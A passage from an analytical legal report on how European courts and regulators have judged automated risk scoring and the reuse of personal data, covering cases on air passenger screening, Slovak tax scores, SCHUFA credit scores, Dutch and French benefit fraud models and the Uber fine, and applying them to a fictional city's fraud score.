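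The court also limited when states may screen flights within the EU. According to the press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), a state may process data from all such flights only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise, it must limit screening to particular routes, travel patterns or airports where there are grounds for it.

The court also excluded self-learning systems (machine learning) that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review, because the directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria. It added that such systems can make it impossible to understand why a program matched a particular person, which would undermine both the human check and the passenger's chance of challenging the match in court.

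These two reasons lead to different rules. If the problem is unsupervised change, a unit could train a neural network on past cases, have staff approve it and then freeze it. An auditor could confirm compliance by comparing the model in use with the approved version. If the problem is opacity, the frozen network may be just as objectionable, because nobody may be able to explain its matches. The wording of the prohibition supports the reading based on unsupervised change, but much of the court's reasoning supports the one based on opacity.

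The ruling is more detailed about human review. States must give reviewers clear and precise rules, including objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Reviewers must also check that the automated processing did not discriminate, and the unit must document its work so that others can verify that it was lawful. The criteria must take account of circumstances in a passenger's favor as well as suspicious ones. Staff must revise them regularly to keep false matches as low as possible, but the court set no acceptable level.

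### Phone and internet traffic

A French law allowed the government to make telecoms companies run automated analyses of their customers' traffic and location data to find connections that might reveal a terrorist threat. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, challenged the law, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in October 2020. The analysis did not identify anyone at first, but the authorities could identify a user later if the software found a possible threat. The court therefore treated the data of everyone the software screened as personal data.

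The court considered the interference particularly serious because the screening covered nearly everyone who used the networks. Only a serious threat to national security could justify it, and only for a strictly limited time. The threat had to be genuine and either present or foreseeable, and a court or an independent authority with binding powers had to be able to verify it. Because the result depended on the aim, a better model or a more careful reviewer would not have made the same screening lawful for detecting ordinary crime.

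The court repeated that models must be specific and reliable, and that a person must re-examine positive results. It added that a model may not rely on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, "in isolation". An auditor can easily identify a rule that flags people by religion alone, but the phrase leaves open how many other variables a model must contain before it may include religion, and how much weight religion may then carry.

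It is unclear how far the national security condition extends to other kinds of profiling. The German Bundestag's *On the data protection requirements set out in the CJEU judgment* (2021), a briefing from the parliament's Europe section, considers whether it rules out permanent analysis of communications to detect crimes such as child pornography. The condition probably does not carry over directly to benefit scores. The Hague District Court decided that the European Court of Human Rights' cases on mass interception of communications could not be applied directly to SyRI, which linked files that agencies already held. A city that scores its 10,000 benefit recipients can make the same distinction, but it still needs an aim serious enough to justify using the data.

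### Tax risk scores in Slovakia

Slovak law requires shops to send every receipt in real time to a central database, known as eKasa. The tax authority combined the receipts with other data to list risky businesses, and its staff used the list to decide whom to inspect. Thirty-three members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to review the law. Husovec's *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making* reproduces the main passages of the 2021 ruling.

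The court rejected the risk scoring before considering proportionality. The statute regulated the collection of receipts but did not mention scoring, which the tax authority had introduced by a management decision. The court held that a "silent law" could not authorise an automated assessment of individuals. It noted that it had no details of how the system worked and did not need them. This is the easiest check in these rulings to copy, because an auditor only has to look for a legal provision that covers the scoring as well as the data collection.

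The court also explained what parliament would have to consider if it passed such a provision. This guidance was not the basis of the decision, but it is the fullest list of safeguards in any of the rulings. Saving public money is not a sufficient reason to automate. A public interest in collecting data does not prove the same interest in reusing it, a position close to purpose limitation. The law must also provide for transparency, protection of the individual and collective supervision.

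The court used "collective supervision" to mean independent control before and after a system starts, through means such as audits, statistics and quality reviews of sample decisions. It thought data protection law insufficient for this because that law relies on individuals to enforce their rights, and correcting one person's score does not fix the fault that produced it. Officials who use the system must know its weaknesses, and its use must be logged. If a private supplier built the system, trade secrets do not justify withholding the necessary information. As a last resort, a court or another authority must be able to order the state to stop using it.

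The ruling also covers scores that merely assist a decision. The court treated automated assessment as an interference with a person's rights whether or not it has consequences, and it observed that officials often fail to correct the software's output. According to a University of Antwerp commentary, this is an important difference from Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A tax inspection usually follows several small human decisions, such as drawing up an audit plan, and these can take it outside Article 22 even if the score had the most influence.

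### The childcare benefits affair

A state can also act disproportionately after a score flags someone. Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of fraudulent claims for childcare benefits. For part of that time, it selected claims for checks using a risk model that counted non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials often reclaimed a full year's benefit because of a small error or a missing document, and many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court in such cases, accepted that the law required full repayment until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could adjust the repayment to the circumstances. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

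A more accurate model would have put fewer innocent parents under suspicion, but it would not have made the repayments fair. If a parent had failed to pay €200 of their own share of the childcare costs, the model would have been right to flag the claim, but a demand for €10,000 would still have been disproportionate. An audit therefore has to cover the sanctions that a score can trigger as well as the score itself. According to the Antwerp commentary, nobody invoked Article 22 in the affair, although many victims recalled officials telling them that the algorithm had selected them.

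### The French family benefits score

Recent EU rulings on scores have mostly dealt with credit scoring. The largest known challenge to a state score is in France, where the family benefits agency, CNAF, estimates the risk that a household has been overpaid. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports 13 million scores a month, affecting 32 million people. According to CNAF (2026), the score is one of three main ways local offices choose files to check, and another is an inconsistency found by staff, the agency's software or a partner organisation. A check generally covers the whole file rather than a single benefit.

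The claimants asked CNAF to abandon the score. CNAF refused in September 2024, and they challenged the refusal before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In a brief available from ANAS, a social workers' association and one of the claimants, they argue mainly that the processing is disproportionate to the aim of fighting overpayments. The coalition has grown to 25 organisations and wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across the Union.

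Some of the most useful evidence comes from the agency's own documents. In CNAF (2025), the minutes of a working group of its ethics committee, single parents account for 49% of the top 1% of scores under the model introduced in 2018, but only 27% of large, long-lasting overpayments. If those overpayments are the right target, single parents' share of the highest scores is almost twice what it should be. CNAF could reply that the model is also meant to detect other overpayments, but it would then have to show that single parents have more of those. The same minutes record that 37% of the files with the highest scores had no check within 12 months, so a high score was less decisive than the claimants' case might suggest. That also raises the question of why the agency needs to score everyone every month.

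The working group expected the burden of proof to fall on the agency. It also noted that the Council of Europe has called for an end to such targeting models since 2017, and took this to mean that agencies should select files at random or at least justify targeting very rigorously. Random sampling is an obvious alternative to consider when testing necessity, because it avoids profiling people and gives every household the same chance of being checked. In the SyRI case, the claimants had offered no comparable evidence on their alternative.

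The case also shows why auditors need old versions of a score. CNAF began using a new model in January 2026 and published its source code on 15 January, but the refusal being challenged in court concerns the 2018 model. La Quadrature du Net (2026) asked for that version on 28 January and had received no reply when it filed its observations in February. The group expected a hearing in spring 2026, and no judgment appears to be public yet.

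### Do the courts actually balance?

Critics of proportionality often complain that courts rarely reach the balancing step, or pass over it quickly. These rulings largely support that complaint. The Slovak court stopped at the lack of a legal basis. In its ruling on air passengers, the EU Court of Justice focused mostly on necessity, narrowing the system to a scope it considered acceptable. Even the Hague court, which framed its decision as a question of fair balance, mainly listed safeguards that the law lacked.

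The SyRI ruling also contains very little evidence to weigh. The fraud estimates measure the whole problem, but the relevant gain is the additional fraud that SyRI would catch. The court had no figure for that gain or for the number of people SyRI wrongly flagged. It also said that it was not its task to set the value of the competing interests "as it sees fit", which is consistent with de Hert's view that European courts leave themselves discretion when they apply the test.

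The ruling on traffic data is an exception because the court did balance aims against intrusion. It ranked the possible aims by importance and held that only national security could outweigh so broad an intrusion. However, it compared categories of aim and intrusion rather than the measured effects of a particular system. The judges in the other cases had a fair excuse for not balancing, since a court that cannot see a model or its results has nothing reliable to weigh. They may have been right to demand verifiable evidence first.

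An auditor can therefore draw preconditions from the rulings, but few limits on harm. Even if the fictional city met every condition below, no ruling would set how many wrongful investigations are acceptable for each case of fraud it finds. Its council would have to set that number, and a court could later disagree. The table restates the holdings as conditions that an outsider could check, and its last column marks where someone would still have to supply a definition or a pass mark.

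| Condition | Evidence to ask for | Where it comes from | Clear or vague? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for the scoring itself | The provision that authorises scoring, not only data collection | eKasa | Clear in Slovakia; the SyRI court left the quality of the legal basis undecided |
| Fixed criteria | Every version of the model, with a dated human approval for each change | Air passengers | Partly vague: a frozen but unexplainable model may or may not pass |
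| Known error rate | The share of matches that reviewers reject, and the method of counting | Air passengers; eKasa asks for error checks | Vague: no court set a maximum, and one accepted a system with five wrong matches in six |
| Human review of each match | A log with the reviewer's reasons, dated before any measure against the person | Air passengers; traffic data | Clear on timing, vague on how thorough the review must be |
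| Independent oversight | A review before launch by a body with no stake in the result, and later inspections | SyRI; traffic data; eKasa | Partly vague: only the traffic data ruling says that the reviewer's decision must bind |
| Defined databases | A complete list of sources, compared with the data the system actually receives | Air passengers; SyRI | Clear for air passengers; vague for benefits, where 17 broad categories without an independent prior review were too many but no court said how many would be acceptable |
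| Protection against discrimination | Results for different groups, and a list of sensitive variables | All four rulings | Vague: no court chose a measure or a permitted difference between groups |

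## When have courts let data move from one setting to another?

The fictional city's fraud score uses tax records and water readings, neither of which was collected to detect benefit fraud. Whether the score may use such data is a separate question from how well it performs. European courts judge reuse by who collected the data, how, and for what purpose, rather than treating it as wrong in itself. These criteria partly overlap with the five parameters of contextual integrity.

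### Could the police collect the data again?

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguishes two kinds of data reuse by the police. In the simpler kind, the purpose stays the same. This requires that the authority that collected the data use it for the same task and to protect the same legal interests, such as people's lives. Police who meet all three conditions may use the data as a lead for new inquiries, even without the concrete danger or suspicion they needed to collect it.

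Any other use changes the purpose, and data from intrusive surveillance must then pass a test of hypothetical re-collection, which the court set out in a 2016 ruling on the Federal Criminal Police Office. Authorities may use the data for the new purpose only if the constitution would allow them to collect it again for that purpose by comparably intrusive means. Suppose police tap a phone to stop a planned murder and overhear both a plan for a second killing and an admission of minor benefit fraud. They may act on the plan because they could have tapped a phone to prevent the second killing, but they may not pass the admission to the benefits office because minor benefit fraud would not have justified a tap.

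The test requires only that the importance of the new purpose match. Police do not need the same degree of danger or suspicion as before, as long as the data give them a specific basis for further investigation. The court is stricter about data from home surveillance and covert computer searches, where every new use requires an acute danger or at least a sufficiently identifiable one.

In contextual integrity terms, the "same authority" condition requires the recipient to stay the same. Hypothetical re-collection works more like a transmission principle, since the conditions under which police obtained the data still restrict how they can use it later. But the court compares the importance of purposes rather than the norms of settings, so a serious enough crime can justify using records from almost any setting. An analyst of contextual integrity would first record a breach and then consider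 whether the benefits excuse it.

The court also held that data from another authority count as used for a changed purpose, even when they are already stored in the recipient's own system. To follow this rule, police have to label data by origin. An auditor can check for these labels without judging whether the reuse is justified.

The court designed the re-collection test for intrusive surveillance, so it applies to ordinary administrative records only by analogy. The auditor can still usefully check whether any law would let the benefits office demand a household's water readings directly. If no such law exists, the city needs a good explanation for obtaining them indirectly. If one does, the test adds little, and the remaining question is whether that law is proportionate.

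### Analysis as an interference of its own

In 2017, the German state of Hesse bought the analysis platform Gotham from the software company Palantir. Police used it to search case files, telephone traffic data and the contents of seized phones at once. By the court hearing in December 2022, 2,099 people had access, and police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. Hamburg had passed a nearly identical law but had not yet used it.

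The court found that purpose limitation alone might not justify this kind of analysis. The principle dates from a time when people mostly reviewed and linked records by hand, which limited how much they could learn. Software removes that limit and can produce suspicions that were not in any of the files. Automated analysis can therefore be a separate interference that needs its own justification, even if each record may lawfully be reused.

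So checking a score's inputs one by one is not enough. For the Bundesverfassungsgericht, the seriousness of the interference depends on the type and amount of data and on the method of analysis. A simple search for matches on a known name is relatively mild. The interference is more serious when software looks for statistical patterns without starting from a known fact, and particularly serious when the software rates how dangerous a person is. It is less serious if the results concern places rather than people, or if staff must add each file by hand.

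Serious forms of analysis are permissible only to protect particularly weighty interests, and only when there is at least a sufficiently identifiable danger. The legislature can set a lower threshold if it restricts the data and methods tightly enough. For analysis meant to prevent future crimes, Hesse and Hamburg had neither set the higher threshold nor restricted the data and methods tightly enough. The court declared Hamburg's provision void and let Hesse keep its provision until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under much stricter conditions. Police had to explain in writing, in every case, why the conditions were met and the data were suitable. About 12,000 of the 14,000 yearly cases had relied on the unconstitutional provision.

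The court explained the rules on purpose limitation but did not decide whether the two states' use of the platform had followed them, because the complainants had not argued that point sufficiently. The court's scale of seriousness also concerns police work, and a benefits office could argue that its own investigations are milder. But the city's score has two of the features that worried the court. It evaluates individuals, and it can direct investigators to people who have done nothing to prompt suspicion.

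### Reuse inside one company

In April 2018, after a server failure, the Hungarian internet and television provider Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It did not delete the copy after fixing the fault. In September 2019, an ethical hacker accessed the data, which covered some 322,000 people, and told the company. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi about €248,000.

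The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considered the copy in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (CJEU, 2022). It held that compatibility is at issue only if the new purpose differs from the original one. In that case, the GDPR's compatibility factors serve to establish a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes and to protect customers' legitimate expectations. Digi had collected the data to perform its contracts, and errors in the database could disrupt the service customers were paying for. The court saw a specific link and no departure from customers' expectations, but left the final assessment to the Hungarian court.

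The parties disagreed about what the new purpose was. Digi said it had made the copy to guarantee access to subscribers' data until it corrected the errors. It considered this purpose identical to the original one, in which case no compatibility test would have been needed. The authority described the purpose as testing and error correction, and the CJEU worked from a similar description in the Hungarian court's request. A company can therefore avoid the compatibility test by describing its purposes broadly enough, unless someone else has the power to redescribe them.

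It is also debatable how many of the factors a company must satisfy. *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, an article on the case from the law firm Bird & Bird, includes the view that meeting one may be enough. That is hard to reconcile with the ruling, which requires national courts to consider the factors in light of all the circumstances. For example, a company could reuse data for a purpose closely linked to the original one and still harm customers by exposing their medical records.

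The delay in deleting the data was a clearer problem. Under the storage limitation rule, an organisation may keep identifiable data only as long as its purposes require. Digi called the delay an oversight, but the court considered that irrelevant. Contextual integrity works less well here because the copy stayed within the same company, with the same subjects and types of data, so the description of the flow hardly changed until the hacker became a new recipient. An analyst could object to the 18 months of storage only by treating "delete after testing" as part of the transmission principle.

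Compatibility matters less when a law provides for the reuse. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* summarises a Swedish dispute over an electronic staff register compiled for tax control and later demanded as evidence in a civil case. The test in that case was whether the change of purpose was necessary and proportionate.

### When a public register deletes an entry

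A German court can release an insolvent person from their remaining debts, and the public insolvency register shows this for six months. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, copied the entries and kept them for three years, the period set by an industry code of conduct that the data protection authority had approved. Two people released from their debts asked SCHUFA to delete its copies. It refused, arguing that the six-month limit did not apply to it.

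In *UF and AB v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), the court ruled that a credit agency may not rely on its legitimate interests to keep information about a person's release from debt after the public register has deleted it. The court accepted that lenders have a legitimate interest in assessing borrowers. But the release is meant to let people return to economic life, and a negative entry at a credit agency can make it harder for them to meet basic needs. By limiting the register's retention period to six months, the German legislature had already decided when the debtor's interests should prevail over the public's interest in the information.

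The court also left open whether SCHUFA could copy the data during those six months. It told the German court to examine whether SCHUFA strictly needed its own copy while anyone could consult the register, and noted that holding the same data in several places increases the interference. This is close to Nissenbaum's view that norms still apply to publicly available information. The time limit is one of the conditions under which the register discloses the information, and SCHUFA dropped that limit when it copied the data.

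An auditor can apply this ruling by comparing two dates, but only because a legislature set the time limit. EU law sets no fixed period for insolvency registers, so courts in a country with a three-year register might reach a different result for the same practice. The city's water readings have no comparable deadline unless the water supplier or a law has set one.

### A fraud list without a defined purpose

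The Dutch tax authority, which was responsible for the childcare benefits affair, ran a list of fraud signals called FSV (Fraude Signalering Voorziening) from November 2013 to February 2020. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes the list in *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021). Signals came from anonymous tips, the police, municipalities and the tax authority's own fraud-detection algorithms. Staff also recorded other public bodies' requests for information. Staff consulted the list when assessing tax returns and benefit claims, and the tax authority also used it in debt collection and in some models that estimated fraud by businesses.

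A suspicion can easily lose its context on such a list. A neighbour's tip may justify a phone call to check a claim, but a debt collector who sees only a fraud signal may treat it as fact. The regulator found that staff sometimes labelled people as fraudsters without a thorough investigation. Staff also often failed to record that an investigation had cleared someone, so the suspicion remained.

In its decision to impose a fine, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens counted more than 540,000 signals about over 270,000 people, including hundreds of minors, on the tax authority's list. The law allowed the tax authority to collect information for supervision in specific cases, but was not precise enough to authorise a separate, permanent collection on this scale. The regulator also found that the tax authority had never properly specified the list's purpose.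 This contributed to the list failing the proportionality test, because the harm to people was excessive for an unclear purpose.

The regulator added that a more limited system, or none at all, could have served the purpose. That finding is a little awkward because it is hard to compare ways of reaching an undefined goal, but the regulator presumably meant the tax authority's general task of supervision. The minister accepted the violations. The fines came to €3.7 million, including €750,000 for failing to describe the purpose in advance, according to *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022), a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website.

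An audit of the information flows would also have been incomplete, because the tax authority kept no log of who viewed, changed or exported the data. Staff copied signals into spreadsheets that unauthorised colleagues could open, and it later emerged that the authority had also shared data with other public bodies and private parties. An auditor could have shown that access to the signals was not limited to authorised staff, but could not have identified every recipient.

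### Mobile phone contracts under both tests

A recent German case shows where purpose limitation and contextual integrity raise different questions. Until October 2023, a mobile phone company told SCHUFA whenever a customer started or ended a postpaid contract, even if the customer had always paid on time. It also sent the customer's identifying details. A consumer association asked the courts to ban these transfers altogether.

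In October 2025, Germany's highest civil court held that preventing fraud can justify a mobile phone company's transfer of customers' contract data to the credit agency SCHUFA without their consent (Bundesgerichtshof, *Zulässigkeit der Übermittlung der Positivdaten durch einen Mobilfunkdiensteanbieter an die SCHUFA*, 2025). A fraudster may sign six contracts in a week to obtain expensive phones, or use an invented identity. Before accepting a customer, the company asked SCHUFA how many contracts that person already had with other providers. That count is useful only if the providers report their contracts from the start.

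The court considered several milder measures. Asking for consent would not work because fraudsters would refuse or withdraw it, and records of missed payments usually arrive too late. The association also suggested selling phones and phone service separately, so that only phone buyers would be reported, but the court said it had to take the company's lawful business model as given. The evidence of benefit was thin but undisputed. The company valued its interest in the data at a seven-figure sum a year and said it had rejected many orders because of the data.

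Purpose limitation depends first on what the company told its customers. In its privacy notice, the company listed fraud prevention and the risk of unpaid bills as purposes, and told customers that SCHUFA would also use the data for credit scoring. Under the reasoning in the Digi case, a purpose that the company announces when it collects the data is not new, so the compatibility test may never apply. The company still needs a legal ground for the transfer, and the Bundesgerichtshof weighed the interests on that question.

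Under contextual integrity, the test is whether the data transfer fits the norms between phone companies and customers who buy a contract. The sender is the phone company, the recipient is a credit agency and the subject is the customer. The information is the customer's identity and the fact that they have an ordinary contract, which the company passes on automatically and without consent. Some lower courts had said that such blanket reporting was neither usual nor reasonably expected. The Bundesgerichtshof thought customers could reasonably expect it, given the credit risk and the privacy notice, but it cited no survey of what customers actually expect.

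Under both approaches, it matters that the contract data are not very sensitive, that few organisations receive them and that customers are not taken by surprise. The approaches differ on the value of the privacy notice. A company can broaden its stated purposes by adding a sentence to the notice, but it cannot on its own change the social practice that defines a context. This makes contextual integrity harder to evade, but also harder to check, because nobody publishes an official version of the norm. If every provider reports its customers for long enough, however, people may come to expect it whether or not they approve.

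Purpose limitation is the more precise test when the same data serve two uses. A transfer for fraud prevention and a transfer for credit scoring can have the same five parameters and differ only in use, which is why Datta's proposed sixth parameter matters here. Germany's data protection authorities had said in 2018 and 2021 that reporting ordinary contracts to credit agencies generally requires consent. The court distinguished their position because it concerned creditworthiness rather than fraud, and did not decide whether SCHUFA may also use the data in credit scores. In September 2025, a regional court in Lübeck asked the CJEU whether such use rules out the transfer.

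If SCHUFA later sent a score based on these data to a landlord, a contextual integrity test would show the problem more directly, because the sender, recipient and setting would all be new, whatever the original notice said.

### Which criteria give a yes or no?

Courts and regulators have supplied several criteria that an auditor can check from records. Other criteria are less precise than they look because someone has to define a purpose or an expectation. The table pairs each criterion with the closest parameter of contextual integrity.

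| Criterion | Closest parameter | Can an auditor answer yes or no? |
|---|---|---|
| The same authority collected and now uses the data | Recipient | Yes, from source labels |
| The task and protected interests are the same | None of the five; the proposed "use" parameter | Only if the law defines them narrowly |
| The state could lawfully collect the data again | Transmission principle | Yes if a law clearly forbids it; otherwise a court must judge |
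| The organisation stated its purpose by the time of collection | None of the five; the proposed "use" parameter | Yes for the date and wording, no for whether the purpose is specific enough |
| The old and new purposes are closely linked | None of the five; the proposed "use" parameter | No, this needs a judgment |
| People could reasonably expect the reuse | The whole informational norm | No, though surveys could provide evidence |
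| A credit agency deletes insolvency data when the public register does | Transmission principle | Yes, by comparing dates |
| The organisation deletes data once they have served their purpose | Transmission principle | Yes, if it has fixed an end date or event |

The city would get a quick answer on the first criterion. The benefits office is using some data that the tax office and the water supplier collected for other purposes, so it must justify the change. Source labels become less useful once the city has combined everything into one score, because the housing office sees only that score and cannot tell how much of it comes from water use. If the city promised residents that water readings would never affect their housing, an auditor would have to examine the model to find out whether the city had kept its promise.

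## What must a score's maker disclose?

An auditor would have to examine the model to find out whether water readings affected someone's housing, and its maker may refuse access. In EU law, the scored person has the most developed right to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, at least where Article 22 covers the decision. For years, credit agencies avoided this duty by arguing that they only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions.

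### When producing a score is a decision

In a conference presentation, Blasek (2025) shows how this left refused customers without an explanation. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which had calculated it, offered only general information because it had not made the decision to refuse them.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a lender had refused a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. The EU Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract.

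The court based its ruling on how lenders behave, noting that a bank refuses a consumer with an insufficient score "in almost all cases", as quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. It also saw a risk that companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains. If the score counted only as a preparatory step, no one who understood it would have to explain it.

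The court did not say how strong the reliance must be. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with poor scores and 5 of every 100 with good ones clearly relies on the score. If the figures were 60 and 30, the case would be arguable, because people with poor scores may also have lower incomes. An applicant knows only about their own refusal, so they can't calculate either figure. Even so, in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (OLG Nürnberg, 2025), an appeal court in Nuremberg held that it was not enough that the score might have influenced the decision.

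### What counts as an explanation

The next case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract cost €10 a month, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), states that the explanation must enable the customer to "understand and challenge" the decision.

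*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025) requires a scoring agency to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person scored can tell which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that an agency could say how far different data would have changed the result.

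In the fictional city, such an explanation might read: "Your score was 84 and the threshold is 80. Low water use added 12 points." A claimant who had spent two months in hospital could then explain her low water use and point out that she would otherwise have scored 72. The formula would not have helped her, but an auditor needs it to check that water use added 12 points, since a simple explanation can be wrong without the claimant noticing.

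Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The ECJ held that a threat to a trade secret does not in principle rule out the right of access, as datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports. An agency that considers information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. The ECJ found an Austrian rule incompatible with the GDPR because it generally excluded access that would endanger a business secret.

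This procedure lets an independent body look at a secret model, which never happened with SyRI. But the body only decides what the scored person may learn, and need not examine whether the model is accurate or fair. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts disputes about when and how companies must submit their secrets, and more work for the authorities. These disputes are already slow. In one Austrian case (gesetzefinden.at, 2026), a man first asked a credit agency for his data in April 2021, and the Supreme Administrative Court set aside the latest ruling in June 2026.

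### The German judgments of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the Bundesgerichtshof ruled for SCHUFA on appeal in four cases brought against the company (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25) and sent them back to the appeal court in Dresden. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the written reasons are less favorable to SCHUFA than that outcome suggests.

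SCHUFA had already given the claimants their stored data and tables of the scores it had sent out over the previous 12 months (Schebitz, 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*). The tables contained a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or current credit use. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had combined these ratings. A table might rate both credit use and recent card applications as risky, even if one lowers the score by 2 points and the other by 30. Without the weights, a customer can't tell which is worth disputing.

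Rijo reports four main points in the court's reasons:

- If a score was decisive for a contract, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other.
- SCHUFA cannot refuse with a general claim that such an explanation would reveal a protected algorithm.
- Six higher regional courts had demanded too much proof from consumers.
- It is doubtful whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

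The court in Dresden must now establish, for each score, whether the recipient relied on it heavily enough. The claimants must also rewrite two of their requests, which were found too vague. If the doubt about the base score proves justified, people will have a weaker right to an explanation of that score than of the others, even though it is the one SCHUFA shows them most readily.

Consumers can now prove that a score was decisive without the bank's internal documents. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows immediately, the court presumes that the score caused the refusal. Hubrig (2026) calls this the "lightning and thunder rule" in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*.

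Hubrig objects to the rest of the outcome because people get a full explanation only after they have lost the loan or the flat. In Hubrig's view, the court has reduced a right to control one's data to a tool for limiting damage. SCHUFA's best reply is that there is no decision to explain if nobody relied on the score. The GDPR's wording does not fully support that reply because it requires information "at least" for automated decisions, which leaves room for a wider duty.

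The objection matters even more for auditing. If only refused customers receive explanations, an auditor who collects them can't compare refused customers with accepted ones. The explanations might show that late payments lowered people's scores, but not whether the lender accepted others with equally late payments.

### Germany's new disclosure duty

A German statute has since gone further than the court. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026 as part of the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026). It applies to scores that predict behavior for decisions about a contract, and to credit agencies' scores of a person's ability and willingness to pay. The text adopted in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) requires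 the maker of such a score to disclose on request:

1. the personal data and criteria it used;
2. the relative weights of the categories and individual criteria that influence the score most;
3. how informative the particular score is;
4. the scores it produced and who received them.

The maker must keep the necessary information for a year. Nothing in this list depends on a refusal, so the law addresses much of Hubrig's objection. The disclosure clause contains no limit to scores that count as automated decisions, though a credit agency might argue that the limit applies because the section is framed as an exception to Article 22.

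The third item is the hardest to satisfy. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the committee report on the law, suggests giving a Gini coefficient and comparing the person's score with those of other parts of the population. The coefficient measures how well a model separates people who pay from people who default:

G = 2A − 1

Here A is the probability that a randomly chosen payer has a better score than a randomly chosen defaulter. A model that guesses has A = 0.5 and G = 0. If the payer has the better score in 80% of pairs, G is 0.6, and a perfect ranking gives G = 1. G describes the model as a whole, whereas the law concerns the particular score. A customer with 20 years of records and one with a single phone contract would receive the same coefficient, even if the second customer's score is much less reliable.

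Section 37a also bars certain data from these scores, including age, gender, names, addresses, bank account transactions and data from social networks. SCHUFA's 2023 letters listed date of birth, gender and sometimes address data among its data types. A customer can now compare the disclosed criteria with the barred data. The law also forbids processing the finished score for other purposes. Datta wanted to add this kind of rule about use to contextual integrity.

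SCHUFA has simplified its method. Blasek counted six industry scores drawing on more than 250 criteria. Huertas (2026) reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that SCHUFA, which holds data on more than 68 million people, introduced a new method on 17 March 2026. The new score has twelve criteria. Hubrig doubts that it is as transparent as SCHUFA claims, but a company that advertises its criteria will find it harder to argue that explaining them would ruin its business.

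Even if the city is in Germany, its benefit claimants cannot use section 37a, because the fraud score concerns neither a contract nor creditworthiness. They have to rely on the GDPR, and the city will probably argue that a caseworker makes the decision.

### Did a person really decide?

In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber, mainly for automated decisions about drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and permanently if the reviews stayed low. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had not told drivers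 enough about them. Uber has stopped the violations but appealed the fine, and there is no final court decision.

The authority objected to temporary deactivations as well as permanent ones because drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked. This suggests that a review counts as human involvement in the decision only if it comes before the harm. If an employee restores an account after three days, the driver has still lost three days' income. The board's summary does not explain how the authority tested for human involvement, so the case gives little guidance on how thorough a prior review must be.

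Germany's section 37a gives people a right to challenge a decision based on a score, present their view and have a person decide. The Bundestag committee's cost estimate is based on about 20,000 challenges a year, at 15 minutes each. The committee assumed that people would make eight million requests for information, that 5% of these would reveal something negative, and that 5% of the people affected would bring a challenge. Although these assumptions are rough, a clerk with 15 minutes to find the data and write a reply could correct a debt recorded under the wrong name, but would hardly have time to question the model.

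Better evidence comes from what reviewers do with the cases they receive. Belgian staff rejected at least five of every six matches in the air passenger system, so they were not approving whatever the software produced. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret. If the city's caseworkers drop only 2 of every 100 flagged cases, the score may be very accurate, or the caseworkers may simply trust it. The results of the other 98 investigations would help distinguish the two. If 60 of them find no fraud, the score is not very accurate, and the auditor should check whether the files already contained signs of innocence that the caseworkers missed.

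### Access to the whole system

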